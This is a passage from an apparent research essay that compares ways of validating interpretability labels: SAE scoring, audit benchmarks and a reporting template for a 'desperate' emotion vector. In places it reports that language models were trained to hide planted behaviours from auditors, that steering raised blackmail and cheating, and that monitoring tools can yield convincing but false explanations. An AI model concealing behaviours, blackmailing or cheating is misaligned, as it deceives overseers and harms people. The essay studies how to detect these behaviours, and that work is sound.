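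The criteria follow from the one-to-one ideal, but not all of them follow from the aim of explaining behaviour. Monosemanticity clearly does, because attributing an answer to a feature with two meanings is ambiguous. Completeness does too, if the explanation is meant to cover everything the model uses. The case for non-redundancy is weaker, since a researcher who knows that two features represent anger can add their contributions together. A dead feature never appears in an explanation, so it wastes capacity without misleading anyone. Sparsity can conflict with the aim, because a model might use 200 concepts on one token, and a readable list of 20 would leave most of them out.

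The criteria also assume a choice of which concepts to count. Zhang and Wang say that monosemanticity applies only to a fixed set of concepts at a stated level of detail. "Negative emotion" and "fear" could each have one feature, or they could count as overlapping descriptions of the same thing. The framework helps explain why each metric matters, but it can't supply the list of concepts a standard would need.

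Zhang and Wang's test for redundant SAE features fits emotion vectors badly. They count two features as redundant if their writing directions have a cosine of at least 0.7, so the vectors for near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" would be duplicates. But researchers built emotion vectors to study particular emotion words, not to divide up everything in the model without overlap.

### Dominance-aware scoring

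A dictionary's label score is usually a plain average, so a feature that is almost always silent counts as much as one that is active all the time. Zhang and Wang instead group features by dominance, the share of total activation strength that a feature supplies on an input:

dominance of feature i = |fᵢ| / (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |f_m|)

If three features are active on an input at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominances, or shares of the total activation, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is its average dominance over many inputs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. If every feature contributed equally, ten features out of 4,096 would supply 0.24%.

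Their scoring method, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), works as follows:

1. Rank the features by mean dominance, divide them into four equal groups and sample from each group.
2. Have a language model write a label for each sampled feature.
3. Pick three passages on which the feature has low, medium and high activation.
4. Give a judge model the label and the passages, without the activations, and ask it to rank them.
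5. Score the label by how often the whole ranking is correct. Guessing would succeed one time in six.

Ranking can catch labeling errors that yes-or-no questions miss. Zhang and Wang took 80 artificial features and compared each correct label with one that swapped the medium and high activations. DAME identified the correct label for all 80 features, while methods that only test whether a feature fires did so for at most 22.

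Zhang and Wang then evaluated over 600 SAEs. Labels for the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. About a third of the SAEs did not show this gap, and it depended heavily on the SAE's design. The most dominant features scored 5.9 points lower in BatchTopK SAEs, 5.1 lower in TopK and 4.0 lower in Matryoshka, but slightly higher in JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, where the difference wasn't significant. The average gap persisted when they compared features that fire equally often, and when they changed the models that wrote and judged the labels. The effect does seem real, at least for the TopK family, but "systematically less interpretable" is a strong description of a 2.3-point difference.

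The redundancy result is larger. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Some near-duplicates share a writing direction but fire in different places, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, in an SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Their writing directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same next token by a similar amount.

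An automatic labeller would give these two features different names because it labels features only by where they fire. Both names could score well even though the features have nearly the same effect on the output. The same could happen with emotions if one feature produced "anger" in dialogue and another produced it in narration.

Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. But dominance measures only activation strength, and a weakly active feature might affect later layers more than a strongly active one. Weighting features by how much removing them changes the output would fit that description better.

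### Judging tools by tasks

Some researchers would rather test whether a tool helps with a concrete problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team would instead measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger safety goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that these tasks should be testable on today's models.

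On this view, the field doesn't need a single standard for what labels mean. If a tool reliably helps people find a hidden flaw, it has captured something useful, even if philosophical disagreements about the label remain unresolved. A high label score matters little if the tool doesn't help. This view also avoids the problem of ground truth, because researchers who plant a flaw know what it is.

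Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, put this into practice with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and had been trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals.

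SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, and steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent. Agents sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The scores therefore measure the tool and the agent together, so a correct label can fail this test because the agent ignored it.

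The results also depend on how researchers plant the flaw. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to diagnose with interpretability tools in some models than in others, and the ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the model being trained. Quirks that a model learned by imitating another model's answers were usually much harder to find. Diagnosing one planted flaw is therefore weak evidence that a tool can diagnose flaws that arise on their own.

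In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations instead of using planted flaws. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30. They think a good explanation should help people predict the effects of such edits.

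Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Giving it an activation oracle, a verbaliser or SAE features did not improve its predictions, and the same was true for predictor models from two other families. One reason is that the tools' output usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but not how they were connected. The verbaliser's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

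This result is a serious problem for using labels to explain behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are wrong. "Parameter names" could be an accurate label without showing that the names caused the error. Karvonen and colleagues did not test emotion vectors. They also excluded steering, because a predictor that could change the model's activations might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

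### What success can hide

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to Nanda's post, objects that a verbaliser might invent the thoughts someone is trying to monitor. The reply tells researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

An experiment in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* shows that the worry is realistic. A verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B began training from entirely implausible descriptions. By the end, 99.3% of its statements were implausible, yet it supported nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a verbaliser that began from plausible descriptions. Reconstruction is a training objective rather than a safety task, but a system can likewise score well on a safety task while producing text that shouldn't be believed.

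A direction can also be useful for a task even if its label is wrong. Suppose the "desperate" direction represents having few options left. If desperation and a lack of options always occur together in the tests, a monitor based on this direction will predict cheating equally well under either name, so its accuracy doesn't show which label is right. A developer who trusts the "desperate" label might then train the model to stay calm. If the lack of options is what causes the cheating, the calm model will still cheat.

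Supporters of the task-based view could answer that the developer should have chosen a task that separates desperation from a lack of options. But that task would test the label, so the two approaches would require the same experiment. For monitoring and steering, starting from the task still seems right, because it tests a tool on what people will use it for. It works less well for welfare assessment, where the aim is to find out whether the label is correct and there is no obvious task that a correct label would help with.

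### A minimal report for "desperate"

Researchers could agree on which results to report before they agree on what counts as passing. The table shows what such a report might look like for the "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and includes Anthropic's later use of such vectors in Claude Mythos Preview.

| Item | Status | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on new text at natural base rates | Partly reported | Top passages fit the label, but there is no precision or recall |
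| Neighbouring concepts | Partly reported | Cosines with the other emotion vectors, but no detection test against close alternatives |
| Change of corpus | Partly reported | Examples from documents, chats and coding sessions, but no score for each |
| Stability across datasets and seeds | Partly reported | Vectors from stories and dialogues mostly agree, but the figure is an average over emotions |
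| Steering in both directions, and with other emotions | Reported | Adding "desperate" increased blackmail and subtracting it reduced blackmail |
| Steering with random and non-emotional directions | Absent | None for the blackmail and cheating experiments |
| Agreement with a second tool | Absent | No SAE or verbaliser results for the episodes in which "desperate" rose |

The first row matters most for monitoring. If desperation is rare in ordinary text, most of a monitor's alarms could be false even though the passages with the highest projections are all convincing examples. Checking this would require people to label passages from the whole range of projections for desperation, without seeing the projections.

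For the second row, the most useful comparisons are with things that aren't emotions. During a long coding session, the vector became active when Claude wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The vector could be labeled "desperate", but "running out of resources" fits at least as well. Passages about tight budgets in which nobody is upset would help distinguish the two labels.

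The evidence on stability is encouraging but limited. Sofroniew and colleagues recomputed their vectors from dialogues instead of stories, then compared the two sets of projections on prompts that imply an emotion. The average r² was 0.66, so one set accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the other. A figure for "desperate" alone would be more informative, as would a comparison with a fresh set of stories.

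Anthropic could fill the two missing rows with existing methods. It used ordinary sentence pairs as steering controls in its evaluation-awareness tests, and it has SAEs and verbalisers for its recent models. Outside researchers could complete the whole report for an open model such as Gemma 2 9B, which has public SAEs, but they could not tell from the result whether the label is right in Claude.
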